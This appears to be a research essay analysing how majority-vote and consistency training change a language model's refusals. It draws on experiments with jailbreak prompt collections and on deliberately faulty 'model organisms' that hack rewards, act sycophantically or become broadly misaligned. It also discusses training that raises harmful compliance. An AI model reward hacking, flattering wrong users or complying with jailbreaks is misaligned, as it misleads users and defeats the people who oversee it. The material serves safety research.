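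The same paper includes a test outside mathematics, using Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. TTRL lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy on these from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with a logic checker raised it to 78.5%. Voting may have failed here because a puzzle with two characters has only four possible answers, so wrong answers can't scatter as they do in a competition problem, and lucky hits are less likely. The experiment did not test this explanation.

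### Why a model's samples are not a jury

A model's samples on a single question are independent, but the jury theorem also requires each sample to be more likely right than wrong. A model that meets this condition on average can fall far short of it on particular questions.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time overall. If it had a 60% chance on every question, a majority of 101 samples would be right 98% of the time. Suppose instead that it is right 90% of the time on three-fifths of questions, and 15% of the time on the rest because of some misconception. Its average is still 60%, but a majority of 101 samples is now right on almost all of the first group and almost none of the second, for a total of 60%, which is no better than a single sample.

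Across questions, the model's errors are no longer independent. If one sample is wrong, a second sample on the same question is wrong 74% of the time, rather than the 40% expected if errors were independent. Real models fall between these extremes. Voting raised the accuracy of Gkountouras and colleagues' base model from 66.0% to 83.1%. If that model had been equally likely to succeed on every problem, a majority of 31 samples would have been right about 97% of the time.

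Asking several models helps only as far as their mistakes differ. A standard formula for the effective number of independent voters is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between any two being right. In the example above, ρ is 0.56. If the property company's 20 agents were all built on one base model and shared its errors to that degree, their votes would count as about 1.7 independent votes. Adding more agents of the same kind could never raise this above 1.8.

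Models from different companies may share errors too, because they learn from much of the same text and sometimes from one another's outputs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Yang and colleagues conclude more generally that feedback becomes more exposed to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

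### Refusals often have no answer key

Every question in these experiments had a known answer, which made it possible to check when the majority was wrong. The question of whether to refuse a request often has no known answer, so what follows is an inference from the mathematics results.

The property company's model might refuse 15% of the time when asked to write the misleading letter to tenants, and also 15% of the time when asked for an ordinary reminder about late rent. The refusals are justified in the first case and excessive in the second, but a majority vote removes both. How often a model refuses depends on its training and the wording of the request, as well as on whether there is a good reason to refuse, so a low refusal rate is not evidence that refusing is right or wrong.

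The argument that most minority outputs are errors may still hold for refusals overall. If most requests are harmless, most outvoted refusals are probably excessive, and a majority vote might give the right result on 95 prompts out of 100. But the five failures could be the only five harmful requests, in which case the model would have lost every refusal worth keeping despite being 95% accurate.

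Lucky hits can't help either when the only options are to refuse or comply. If the vote wrongly favours complying, responses that comply get 1 and those that refuse get 0, so every reward is wrong. On AIME 2024, only 37% of labels were correct, but 92% of rewards were. With two options, only 37% of rewards would have been correct.

Deciding by simple majority also means treating the two possible mistakes as equally bad. Criminal trials in the United States require a unanimous jury to convict for serious offences, because a wrongful conviction is considered worse than a wrongful acquittal. The same reasoning applies to the letter. Let q be the probability that writing it would be wrong, and suppose that wrongly writing it does nine times as much harm as wrongly refusing. Refusing is then the better choice whenever 9q is greater than 1 − q, or q is above 10%. If the 15% of samples that refuse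 were a fair estimate of q, the company should refuse, even though 85% of samples comply. The estimate may not be fair, but even an ideal jury wouldn't justify a threshold of one half here.

Some refusals rest on facts. The tenants either have a right to contest the eviction or they don't, so a refusal based on that right can be checked in the same way as a step in a proof. Other refusals rest on judgements about which informed people disagree, such as how much exaggeration is acceptable in an advertisement. The jury theorem doesn't apply to those, because it assumes that one option is correct.

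### Minority judgements among human annotators

Researchers who use human labels faced a similar problem before anyone took majority votes over a language model's answers. To build a filter for abusive comments, developers typically ask several people to label each comment, then train the model on the majority label and discard the rest. As with refusals, some dissenters are mistaken, while others have noticed something the majority missed or hold a different view of what is offensive.

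Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained classifiers to predict each annotator's label separately instead of the majority label. Their main design has one shared network with a separate output for each annotator. Although this design kept the minority judgements, it predicted the majority label as well as or better than a model trained only on majority labels, on seven tasks involving hate speech and emotion. It also indicated more accurately where people would disagree.

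Discarding minority labels can make a system look better than it is. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues re-scored a classifier of toxic comments against the stable opinions of individual annotators instead of a single combined label. Its score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Testing a model against majority votes, when it was also trained on them, could hide a loss of justified refusals in the same way.

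*Jury Learning* (2022), by Gordon, Lam and colleagues, lets developers choose whose judgement counts by specifying the make-up of a jury. The system then predicts how people of that description would vote. When content moderators chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. The *DICES Dataset* (2023), by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, brought this approach to AI safety. More than 100 people rated the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations, and the dataset includes all the individual ratings.

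The parallel between human annotators and model samples only partly holds. Annotators are different people, and part of the case for keeping their judgements is that each has a claim to be heard. Sixty-four samples all come from one model, so if ten of them are refusals, the vote hasn't ignored the views of a group of people. But in both cases, a majority label loses information. It looks the same whether the vote was 33 to 31 or 64 to 0, and it leaves out the reasons on each side.

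*VariErr NLI* (2024), by Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, shows how reasons can separate errors from legitimate disagreement. Annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another and explained each label they gave. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, supported its label. A label counted as an error if its explanation failed this test, however many people had chosen it, and a label chosen by only one person could survive. Reviewers could do the same with the 300 refusals in the property company's records, checking whether the reason given for each is true and relevant to the letter.

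## What happens to refusals under majority-vote training?

Majority-vote training can make refusals more common or rarer. In the main experiment on the subject, described in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) trained five small models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful requests. Harmful responses became rarer in 13 of 15 tests, stayed the same in one and became more common in one. They were already in the minority in 12 of the tests, so a vote would tend to reduce them further. Refusals also seem to win some votes when they are outnumbered, because stock refusals resemble each other and compliant responses vary. Principled refusals may not have that advantage, because they cite the details of a case.

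### How consistently models refuse

A vote changes a behaviour only if the behaviour varies between samples. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to measure how much refusals vary. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label varied across the 20 responses for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model.

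Most of these changes were occasional. Only 7% to 12% of requests had fewer than 16 of 20 responses with the same label. On average across the models, the label changed on 24.9% of requests, but this falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. The labelling model also sometimes gave different labels to identical text, which accounts for at least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5 7B at temperature zero.

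Copyright requests were the least stable. Larsen classed 89.3% of 112 copyright requests as unstable, compared with 22% of 118 hacking requests and none of 15 requests about self-harm. These counts add up to more unstable requests than the study reports for any single model, so they may combine several models. The contrast between topics is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages. Larsen suggests that models respond less consistently when it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

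Training on the most common label could push a model's responses to similar requests in opposite directions. One request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial responses and 3 full ones, while another copyright request drew 2 refusals, 11 partial responses and 7 full ones. After training, the model would refuse the first request more often and partly comply with the second more often.

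Models are more consistent on requests that they refuse at temperature zero. Howard, Su and colleagues (*Refusal-Gated Decoding*, 2026) took the prompts that each of seven open models refused at temperature zero and sampled ten responses to each prompt at temperature 2. For 14.5% to 38% of these prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten responses was a coherent non-refusal, but about 92% of all responses were refusals. Refusal would win the vote on most of these prompts, and training on the result would make non-refusals rarer.

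Refusals seem less dependable when a request breaches professional ethics without being plainly dangerous. *TenetBench* (2026) tests models in Russian against professional codes of ethics. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 187 of 279 requests that conflicted with a code, but only 7 of 279 legitimate requests built on the same scenarios, so its refusals were fairly selective. The model at the other end of the comparison safely refused fewer than 1% of the conflicting requests. These figures count refusals across different requests, so they do not measure how often a model would refuse the same request if asked again. If models are also inconsistent on individual requests of this kind, voting is more likely to remove those refusals than refusals to help with, say, self-harm.

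### Mixing harmful requests into mathematics problems

Khattar and colleagues used TTRL to train two Qwen2.5 models and three Llama 3 models on problems from AMC, a mathematics competition. For every ten problems, they added six harmful jailbreak prompts. The majority label for each prompt came from 64 votes, and a standard run lasted 250 training steps. They applied no penalty for moving away from the original model, so nothing in the reward preserved minority behaviours.

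The jailbreaks came from three collections, and each run used one of them. One collection, Llama artifacts, contains prompts that other researchers had tuned to defeat Llama-3-8B. For each run, a safety classifier judged the model's responses to other prompts from the collection used in that run. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses before and after training.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
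|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama-1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama-3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama-8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL amplifies whichever behaviour is dominant at the start. That fits the 12 tests in which fewer than half of responses were initially harmful, since the harmful rate fell in 11 of them and stayed at 1% in the other. It fits the remaining three tests, which used the Llama artifacts prompts, poorly. Harmful responses rose from 82% to 94% in Qwen-1.5B, as expected, but fell from 90% to 88% in Llama-8B and from 74% to zero in Qwen-0.5B.

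The only rise was in Qwen-1.5B, to 94%. The paper gives its starting rate on these prompts as 76%, 78% and 82% in different places, but the rise is larger than that spread, so it is probably real. But Llama-1B's starting rate on the same collection is 0% in one table and 18% in another, so the measurements can vary a good deal and small changes mean little.

### Why refusals can win when outnumbered

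Khattar and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how TTRL extracts answers. Their software took the final token of each response as its label. This works for mathematics solutions that end with a number, but it counts two refusals as the same answer only if they end with the same token. They report that refusals tended to end in stereotyped ways, so their votes were counted together, while harmful responses varied more in their endings, so their votes were split across several labels.

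This could explain how Qwen-0.5B went from 74% harmful responses to none. At the original rate, 64 responses to a typical prompt would include about 17 refusals and 47 harmful responses. If all the refusals ended with the same token, they would win the vote unless at least 17 of the harmful responses also shared an ending.

Howard and colleagues also found that stock refusals are very uniform. On one set of harmful prompts, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". However, this result is about how refusals begin, while the labels in Khattar and colleagues' experiment came from how they end.

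In another experiment, the software looked for a number in each response and gave an empty label to any response without one. In preliminary runs, this sometimes reduced harmful responses even more, though not consistently across models and collections, possibly because harmful instructions often contain numbers, such as step numbers. They would then be split across several labels, while refusals would share the empty one.

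In the other experiment, every response got a reward of zero if the majority label was not a number. This cancelled most rewards on harmful prompts but kept those on mathematics problems. When Khattar and colleagues applied the rule to Qwen-0.5B with the JailbreakV-28k prompts, the rate of harmful responses no longer fell. This is good evidence that rewards on the harmful prompts caused the earlier fall, but it doesn't show that shared endings decided the votes.

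A method without voting had a similar effect. *Safety Instincts* (2025) describes training that rewards a model for its most confident responses, measured by low entropy. On harmful prompts, these were mostly safe refusals, so training on 15,000 unlabelled prompts made the model safer. Both methods favour predictable responses, and stock refusals are highly predictable.

### What an average rate hides

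The effect of a vote depends on the majority on each prompt. An average rate of harmful responses does not reveal those majorities, but it does limit the number of prompts on which a vote can produce a refusal. Suppose that 74% of a model's responses are harmful and the rest are refusals. Voting would produce the most refusals if the model refused slightly more than half of the time on some prompts and always complied with the others. The first group could contain at most 52% of prompts, because 0.52 × 50% + 0.48 × 100% = 74%. Even then, a vote on each prompt that correctly sorted responses into refusals and compliance would leave harmful responses on 48% of prompts.

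The fall to zero in Qwen-0.5B must therefore have another cause. Pooled votes may explain it, or the effect of training the model to refuse some prompts may have spread to the rest through its shared parameters.

Some of the responses may also have been neither harmful nor refusals. The safety classifier counted harmful responses, so a model that produced irrelevant text would score as well as one that refused. Khattar and colleagues found signs of this kind of breakdown on mathematics problems. After training with WildJailbreak prompts, Llama-1B often answered them with the stock sentence "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0". If a model gave the same reply to a harmful request, the classifier would count it as safe even though the model had not refused.

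Adding harmful prompts lowered mathematics accuracy in every run compared with ordinary TTRL. Khattar and colleagues extended these runs to 350 steps so that the models would train on as many mathematics problems as in ordinary TTRL. Qwen-1.5B started at 24.0% and reached 37.7% with ordinary TTRL, but only 32.3% to 36.0% with harmful prompts added. Eight of the nine Llama runs with harmful prompts ended below the accuracy of the untrained model. Llama-3B, for example, started at 22.0% and reached 31.5% with mathematics alone, but finished between 18.1% and 21.7% with harmful prompts added.

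These losses make the falls in harmful responses harder to interpret, because a damaged model may give fewer harmful responses simply by giving fewer useful responses of any kind. But damage does not always reduce harmful responses. After training with the Llama artifacts prompts, Llama-8B solved none of the mathematics problems but still gave harmful responses to 88% of the jailbreaks.

### Training without any harmful requests

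Most majority-vote training uses only mathematics, so refusals never come up for a vote. Khattar and colleagues tested whether this training still affects refusals, and also tried adding 50 harmless prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of ordinary instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses to JailbreakV-28k prompts under each kind of training.

| Model | Before training | Mathematics only | With harmful prompts | With harmless instructions |
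|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27% | 24% | 5% | 38% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22% | 21% | 10% | 25% |
| Llama-1B | 9% | 7% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama-3B | 4–5% | 4% | 1% | 20% |
| Llama-8B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

Training on mathematics alone made little difference here, and results on the other two jailbreak collections were mostly the same. The exception was Llama-3B on WildJailbreak, where harmful responses fell from 35% to 5%. Adding harmful prompts from that collection to the training data produced a smaller fall, to 16%, so those prompts can't explain the drop to 5%.

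Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, came closer to measuring refusals. They sampled eight solutions to each of 256 mathematics problems, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the solutions that agreed with the majority, and repeated this for three rounds. They then checked how often the model refused mildly harmful requests. With ten requests, the refusal rate seemed to fall by ten percentage points. With 50 requests, it fell by 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points in three repetitions of the test.

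The middle result was statistically significant, but the effect did not appear in the other two. Xu and colleagues therefore claim only that any change was smaller than about eleven points. A loss close to that limit could still be serious. If the property company's successor model refuses to write the misleading letter 15% of the time, a fall of eleven points would remove most of its refusals.

Adding harmless instructions had a clearer effect, making harmful responses more common in all five models. In Llama-3B they rose from 4% to 20%. Khattar and colleagues think the rewards strengthened the general habit of following instructions, including harmful ones, and cite earlier evidence that ordinary instruction tuning can weaken safety training. The vote's role is less clear, because the last token of an open-ended answer is a poor indicator of how well the answer follows an instruction, and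 the experiment did not compare voting with another reward on the same prompts.

Self-training can also weaken safety without a vote. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets problems for itself and learns by solving them. The safe rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model fell to 63.5%. The rate was lower, at 52.25%, when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning. A developer who found fewer refusals after majority-vote training would therefore need a comparison run without voting to know whether the vote was responsible.

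The result with harmless instructions is probably the most relevant to the property company. Its training data might include thousands of ordinary requests for rent reminders and repair notices, but no requests for misleading letters. No majority vote would select against the model's refusal to mislead tenants, but that refusal could still weaken as the model became more compliant in general.

### Why principled refusals may fare differently

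Evidence on how models word their refusals suggests that pooled votes would help some models' refusals more than others'. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, counting reasoning modes as separate models, and sorted the refusals by the reason given. Llama-3.1-8B gave no reason in 77% of its refusals, which often followed a template. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. Only GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, all older than the rest, gave no reason in most of their refusals.

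Khattar and colleagues used Llama models from the same generation as those two, so their results may partly reflect an older, more uniform style of refusal. Newer models need not be large to refuse differently. Qwen3-8B, for example, gave an ethical reason in 87% of its refusals. If someone repeated the experiment with that model, its refusals might gather fewer votes and harmful responses might fall less. This is an inference, because no one has reported the comparison.

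Refusals can lose even when they are in the majority if their votes are split, as in the earlier example of a model that gave six different reasons for not writing the misleading letter. With final-token labels, this could happen even if every refusal gave the same reason, as long as each ended with a different remark about the tenants' rights and every letter ended with the company's name. Refusals had the more uniform endings in Khattar and colleagues' experiment, but compliant responses could easily have them when the request is for a business letter.

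Principled refusals might vary less in their endings than in their reasons. Li and colleagues found that 55% of refusals offered help with something else or proposed a change of topic, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the figure was about 70%. If many refusals closed with a question such as "Would you like help with a different letter?", their last token could be the same question mark. A vote on that token would then count them together even though their arguments differed. If the procedure instead grouped responses by whether they complied, only the frequency of refusal would matter.

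The greater danger may be that refusals are too infrequent to win the vote. Larsen's results suggest that models are least consistent where harm is hard to judge, so a principled refusal that depends on the details of a case may appear in only a minority of samples. Grouping responses by meaning would then make the refusal lose more reliably, because the compliant responses would be counted together instead of splitting the vote.

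Varied wording does not prove that a refusal is principled. Li and colleagues counted a refusal as ethical if it mentioned harm or illegality, which a stock phrase can do. Refusals can also be long and specific but still excessive. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, 2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or otherwise indefensible. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In 57.5% of cases the response engaged with the reasons against the rule, but this generally did not lead the model to help.

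No published experiment appears to have tested directly what majority-vote training does to principled refusals. Khattar and colleagues measured harmful responses, and Xu and colleagues counted refusals without sorting them by reason. Such sorting is practical, though. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) divided refusals by five open models into blunt and principled ones. In a test using unfamiliar principles, 41.5% were principled without the paper's training method and 65.8% with it. In a test on finance, the shares were 94.8% and 99.4%. Software can do much of the labelling. When Li and colleagues compared an automated judge with people, the two agreed on the reason for 72 of 77 refusals. A developer could use similar labels to count principled and stock refusals separately before and after each round of voting.

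## Which behaviours does consistency training remove, and which does it strengthen?

Consistency training can weaken one bad behaviour and strengthen another that was just as common at the start. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to misbehave and then applied seven kinds of consistency training to them. Two of the bad behaviours each appeared in about 77% of responses beforehand. One became rarer in most runs, but the other became rarer in only a quarter. A behaviour's starting frequency, which largely decides a majority vote, is therefore a poor guide to what consistency training does in general. None of the seven methods takes a majority vote and none of the behaviours was a refusal, so any conclusions about principled refusals are inferences.

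### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers call a model with a deliberately induced fault a "model organism". Africa and Mani made 108 of them, each with one of four faults, from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by hard-coding the answers to a test instead of writing a working program. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows from narrow training. Here, models that had learned to give risky financial advice also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user who is wrong. The models learned it from about 20 problems on greatest common divisors in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. In the test, the user's answers were incorrect. A spurious correlation is a shortcut that works only in the training data.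 The training data contained restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a positive rating, and the test reversed that pattern.

Africa and Mani first fine-tuned a model to have a fault. Then, without further training, they used a consistency method to produce pseudo-labels for new prompts. Finally, they fine-tuned the faulty model on those pseudo-labels and measured the fault again. In one case, a Llama model that hacked rewards about 76% of the time gave three responses to each of 500 prompts, and the response it was most confident in became the training target. They used five random seeds for the smaller models and one for the 70-billion-parameter models. They report 602 runs in total, but their results tables add up to 682, apparently because two methods had 80 runs each and the total counts only 80 for both together.

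### The seven methods

Five methods generate pseudo-labels:

- Self-Confidence samples three responses and keeps the one whose tokens the model found most probable on average.
- Diverse-Decoding generates three responses in different ways and lets a separate ranking model choose.
- Multi-View Consistency asks for a plain answer, a step-by-step answer and one in a structured format. It keeps the plain answer only if at least one of the others agrees with it.
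- Self-Refinement asks the model to improve its own draft and keeps the new version.
- Self-Rewarding has the model rate a single response from 0 to 5, then trains on the response with the rating attached.

The other two methods use pairs of prompts. A clean prompt asks a question directly, and a wrapped prompt adds something that tends to cause misbehaviour, such as a user's wrong answer. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to respond to the wrapped prompt as it would to the clean one. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model's internal activity on the wrapped prompt to match its activity on the clean one.

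### What fell and what rose

The table shows how often each fault appeared before consistency training and how that changed. The run counts cover all seven models, but the average changes, given in percentage points, leave out the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Fault | Starting rate | Runs in which it fell | Five pseudo-label methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 111 of 175 | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
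| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 115 of 160 | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 86 of 173 | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 43 of 174 | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The fall in reward hacking depended heavily on the method. ACT and BCT reduced it in 39 of 40 runs, but the other five methods did so in only about half of theirs. Of those five, Diverse-Decoding reduced it by far the most, by an average of 27.7 points. Nearly all of that came from three models, in which reward hacking fell by 61.3, 44.7 and 36.7 points. Judging by the averages, there was almost no net change in the other two.

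ACT and BCT may have reduced reward hacking partly by damaging the models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, models scored 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, compared with about 52% after the other methods. Models that score this low may be unable to exploit a scoring rule. They may also be unable to work out a greatest common divisor, which would make them less likely to correct a user's wrong answer, so damage could also explain some of the rise in sycophancy. The extent of the damage is uncertain because a breakdown of the exam scores by model doesn't match these averages.

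The average rise in sycophancy under the pseudo-label methods came almost entirely from one model. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no instruction tuning, and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. If the five smaller models contributed equally to the average of 4.2 points, sycophancy in the other three rose by only about half a point on average. Africa and Mani conclude that ordinary post-training protects against this effect. Most models the public uses have had such training, so the result may matter more for developers who apply consistency training early.

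The direction of the sycophancy result is also less certain than the number of runs suggests. The 174 runs come from 27 faulty models, each used with up to seven methods, but the significance tests treat every run as independent. The 131 runs counted as failing to reduce sycophancy include any with no change, so sycophancy may not have risen in all of them.

The 70-billion-parameter models behaved differently from the smaller ones. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23.0 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22.2 points. These runs used only two models and one seed, but they suggest that results from small models may not hold for large ones.

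### Does choosing the top-scoring response explain the results?

Africa and Mani prove a simple result about methods that sample several responses and keep the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that a response with score s shows a given behaviour. If the method draws k independent responses, the probability that the one it keeps shows the behaviour is

E[η(S_max)],

the average of η at the highest of the k scores. Drawing more responses pushes that highest score up. Selection therefore makes the behaviour more common if η rises with the score, makes it rarer if η falls, and does nothing if η is flat. With many samples, a majority vote works in much the same way, with the popularity of an answer as its score.

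The property company's model, for example, refuses to write the misleading letter in 15% of samples. Suppose half of its responses score high on confidence and half score low, and refusals make up 5% of the high group and 25% of the low group. Principled refusals might score low because their wording is hard to predict. The highest-scoring of three responses comes from the low group only if all three do, which happens one time in eight. The response the method keeps is therefore a refusal 7/8 × 5% + 1/8 × 25% = 7.5% of the time, half the original rate. If refusals made up 15% of both groups, the rate would stay at 15%.

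In the experiments, scores were only weakly related to misbehaviour. The rate of a given fault usually differed by less than ten percentage points between low-scoring and high-scoring responses. In one 70-billion-parameter model, reward hacking ranged from 47% to 56%. Selection could not have raised the rate among the kept responses by as much as nine points, yet reward hacking rose by an average of 23 points in models of that size.

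Training on a single response, with nothing to select from, also changed behaviour. Africa and Mani varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16 for reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B. A single response gave the largest reduction with Self-Rewarding and came close to the best with Self-Confidence. However, the results were erratic. Diverse-Decoding increased reward hacking with two or four candidates, but reduced it by 61.3 points with three candidates in the main experiment. The stated starting rate also differed, at 22.78% in this test and about 76% in the main experiment. The test therefore provides little evidence about the best number of candidates.

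Greedy self-training, in which the model generates one response at temperature zero and trains on it, is a better comparison. It reduced reward hacking in 14 of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 16 of 20, about as often as the more elaborate methods did. Much of the reduction therefore seems to come from fine-tuning a model on its own outputs, however they are chosen.

Sycophancy, by contrast, changed little under greedy self-training (−0.7 points on average) but rose by an average of 4.2 points under Self-Confidence. It also tended to rise when a separate reward model chose the best response, falling in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average increase was only 1.5 points. Africa and Mani take this as evidence that selecting responses contributes to the rise.

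That evidence is suggestive but thin. The two pseudo-label methods with the largest increases in sycophancy, Self-Refinement (+7.8) and Self-Rewarding (+6.0), don't choose among candidates. Sycophancy fell by 1.7 points on average with Diverse-Decoding, which does. When Africa and Mani compared runs that started from the same faulty model, only Multi-View Consistency differed significantly from greedy self-training, and only before correction for multiple comparisons. Revising, rating or filtering responses may matter as much as selecting them.

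Africa and Mani think the main cause is a shift in the distribution of the training data, because pseudo-labels differ as a group from the model's usual outputs. In one test, they replaced half of the pseudo-labels with responses from another model. Responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama without the fault roughly doubled the reduction in reward hacking, while responses from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model nearly eliminated the reduction.

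A simpler possibility is that almost any further fine-tuning would have removed some of the models' faults, because the models had acquired them through brief, recent fine-tuning. Training the same models on text written by people would test this. Refusals learned over a long period of safety training might be harder to remove.

### Why harmful compliance rose

Africa and Mani also gave the models harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, which scores responses from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a detailed and useful harmful answer). The average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterwards, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. One appendix mistakes higher scores for safer ones and describes the rise as a recovery of safety, but the main text correctly describes it as an increase in harmful compliance.

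In 46.5% of runs, the induced fault became rarer while harmful compliance rose. A developer who tested only for the fault would have recorded these runs as successes.

Selection is unlikely to be the main cause. The two methods that choose among candidates, Self-Confidence and Diverse-Decoding, had average final scores of 0.113 and 0.065, while the other three pseudo-label methods averaged about 0.14 without selection. The general effects of fine-tuning seem a more likely cause, particularly since training on harmless instructions also made models more compliant in the previous section's majority-vote experiments. Africa and Mani give no StrongREJECT score for greedy self-training, which would be the most useful comparison.

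The scores may have risen because further training restored the models' ability to give useful answers, rather than because the models stopped refusing. Several had never had safety training, and a model that has just learned to discuss little except divisors or restaurant reviews might score near zero because it can't usefully answer anything else. Consistent with this, the instruction-tuned Llama, which had learned to refuse, ended with an average score of 0.022, compared with 0.103 for the version without instruction tuning. Counting refusals separately from useless answers would show how much of the change came from each.

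### Are principled refusals brittle or coherent?

Africa and Mani explain why reward hacking and sycophancy moved in different directions by distinguishing brittle behaviours from coherent ones. A brittle behaviour takes many forms and breaks down when the prompt or sampling method changes, so training for agreement tends to remove it. A coherent behaviour survives such changes, so the training reinforces it. In their account, reward hacking is brittle because each trick suits a particular task, while sycophancy is coherent because agreeing with the user works in almost any context.

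They tested this by comparing the pseudo-labels from two Llama models of different sizes on the same prompts. The symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacks varied widely.

This is weak support for the explanation. The sycophancy prompts were all problems about divisors, whereas the reward-hacking tasks ranged from coding to word games, so responses to the reward-hacking tasks would have varied more even without misbehaviour. The comparison also measures how much two models differ, but the theory is about how stable one model's behaviour is.

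Emergent misalignment also fits the theory badly. Africa and Mani define it as coherent misbehaviour, yet it became rarer in 72% of runs. They offer some evidence that its milder forms declined most. In 75 runs, the share of responses rated below 40 out of 100 for alignment with human values fell by 6.7 percentage points, while the share rated below 20 fell by only 1.6. However, severe responses may have been less common to begin with, so this doesn't show that they were more persistent.

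The reversal in the larger models is also hard to count as support for the theory. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack rewards more coherently, which would explain why their reward hacking increased. But if coherence is judged only after a behaviour has risen or fallen, the theory can fit any result. A fair test would measure a behaviour's stability before training and use it to predict whether the behaviour will rise or fall.

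A principled refusal can look brittle or coherent, depending on whether one measures its wording or the decision to refuse. Refusals that cite the details of a case vary in wording, so a comparison of texts like Africa and Mani's would make them look brittle, though the decision could still be very stable. The decision matters more, so the three agents that never write the letter to the tenants are coherent, though they might give a different reason each time. The successor that refuses in 15% of samples has a brittle disposition even if every refusal uses the same sentence.

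Stock refusals of requests that closely resemble those a model was trained to refuse would look coherent by either measure. If the theory is right, consistency training might preserve these refusals and erode principled ones that depend on how a request is framed. The property company could check in advance by rewording the request for the letter in 20 ways and counting how often each agent refuses. No published experiment appears to have tested this prediction.

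### Using consistency training to strengthen refusals

Consistency training can also make refusals more reliable. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, researchers collected harmful requests that a model refused when asked directly but answered when a jailbreak was added. They then used bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) to train the model to give its original refusal to the jailbroken version. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this cut the attack success rate on one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%.

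BCT reduced sycophancy in those experiments but increased it in Africa and Mani's. Africa and Mani think this happened because their models were already sycophantic, even when responding to clean prompts. That is hard to reconcile with their own example, where the clean prompt only asks for a greatest common divisor and doesn't include a user's answer to agree with. A better explanation may be that BCT damaged the models.

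The method assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. The researchers warn that training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only requests that the model had refused when asked directly. Judging from the procedure, that filter could preserve a minority disposition. If a model refused 15% of the time on each of 1,000 similar requests, sampling one response to each would produce about 150 refusals. A majority vote on each request would discard nearly all of them, while the filter would keep only the refusals as training targets. The filter would also preserve excessive refusals, so someone would still have to decide which requests the model should refuse.

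BCT was much more effective than ACT against jailbreaks, leaving an average attack success rate of 5.7%, compared with 38.1%. But after BCT, Gemini answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 88.3% after ACT. The researchers also noticed that ACT produced more refusals with explanations, perhaps because BCT trains the model to reproduce particular wording. BCT might therefore raise the refusal rate while making the refusals more formulaic.

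Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, train the model on its own current responses to wrapped prompts. A frozen copy of the original model sees the clean prompt and acts as the teacher. For each token y_t of the student's response, training reduces

log π_student(y_t | wrapped prompt) − log π_teacher(y_t | clean prompt),

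where both probabilities also depend on the tokens before y_t. Averaged over the student's responses, this difference is smallest when the student behaves on the wrapped prompt exactly as the teacher does on the clean one.

This method would keep a 15% refusal rate at about 15%, as would training on samples without a vote. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher must already show the desired behaviour reliably.

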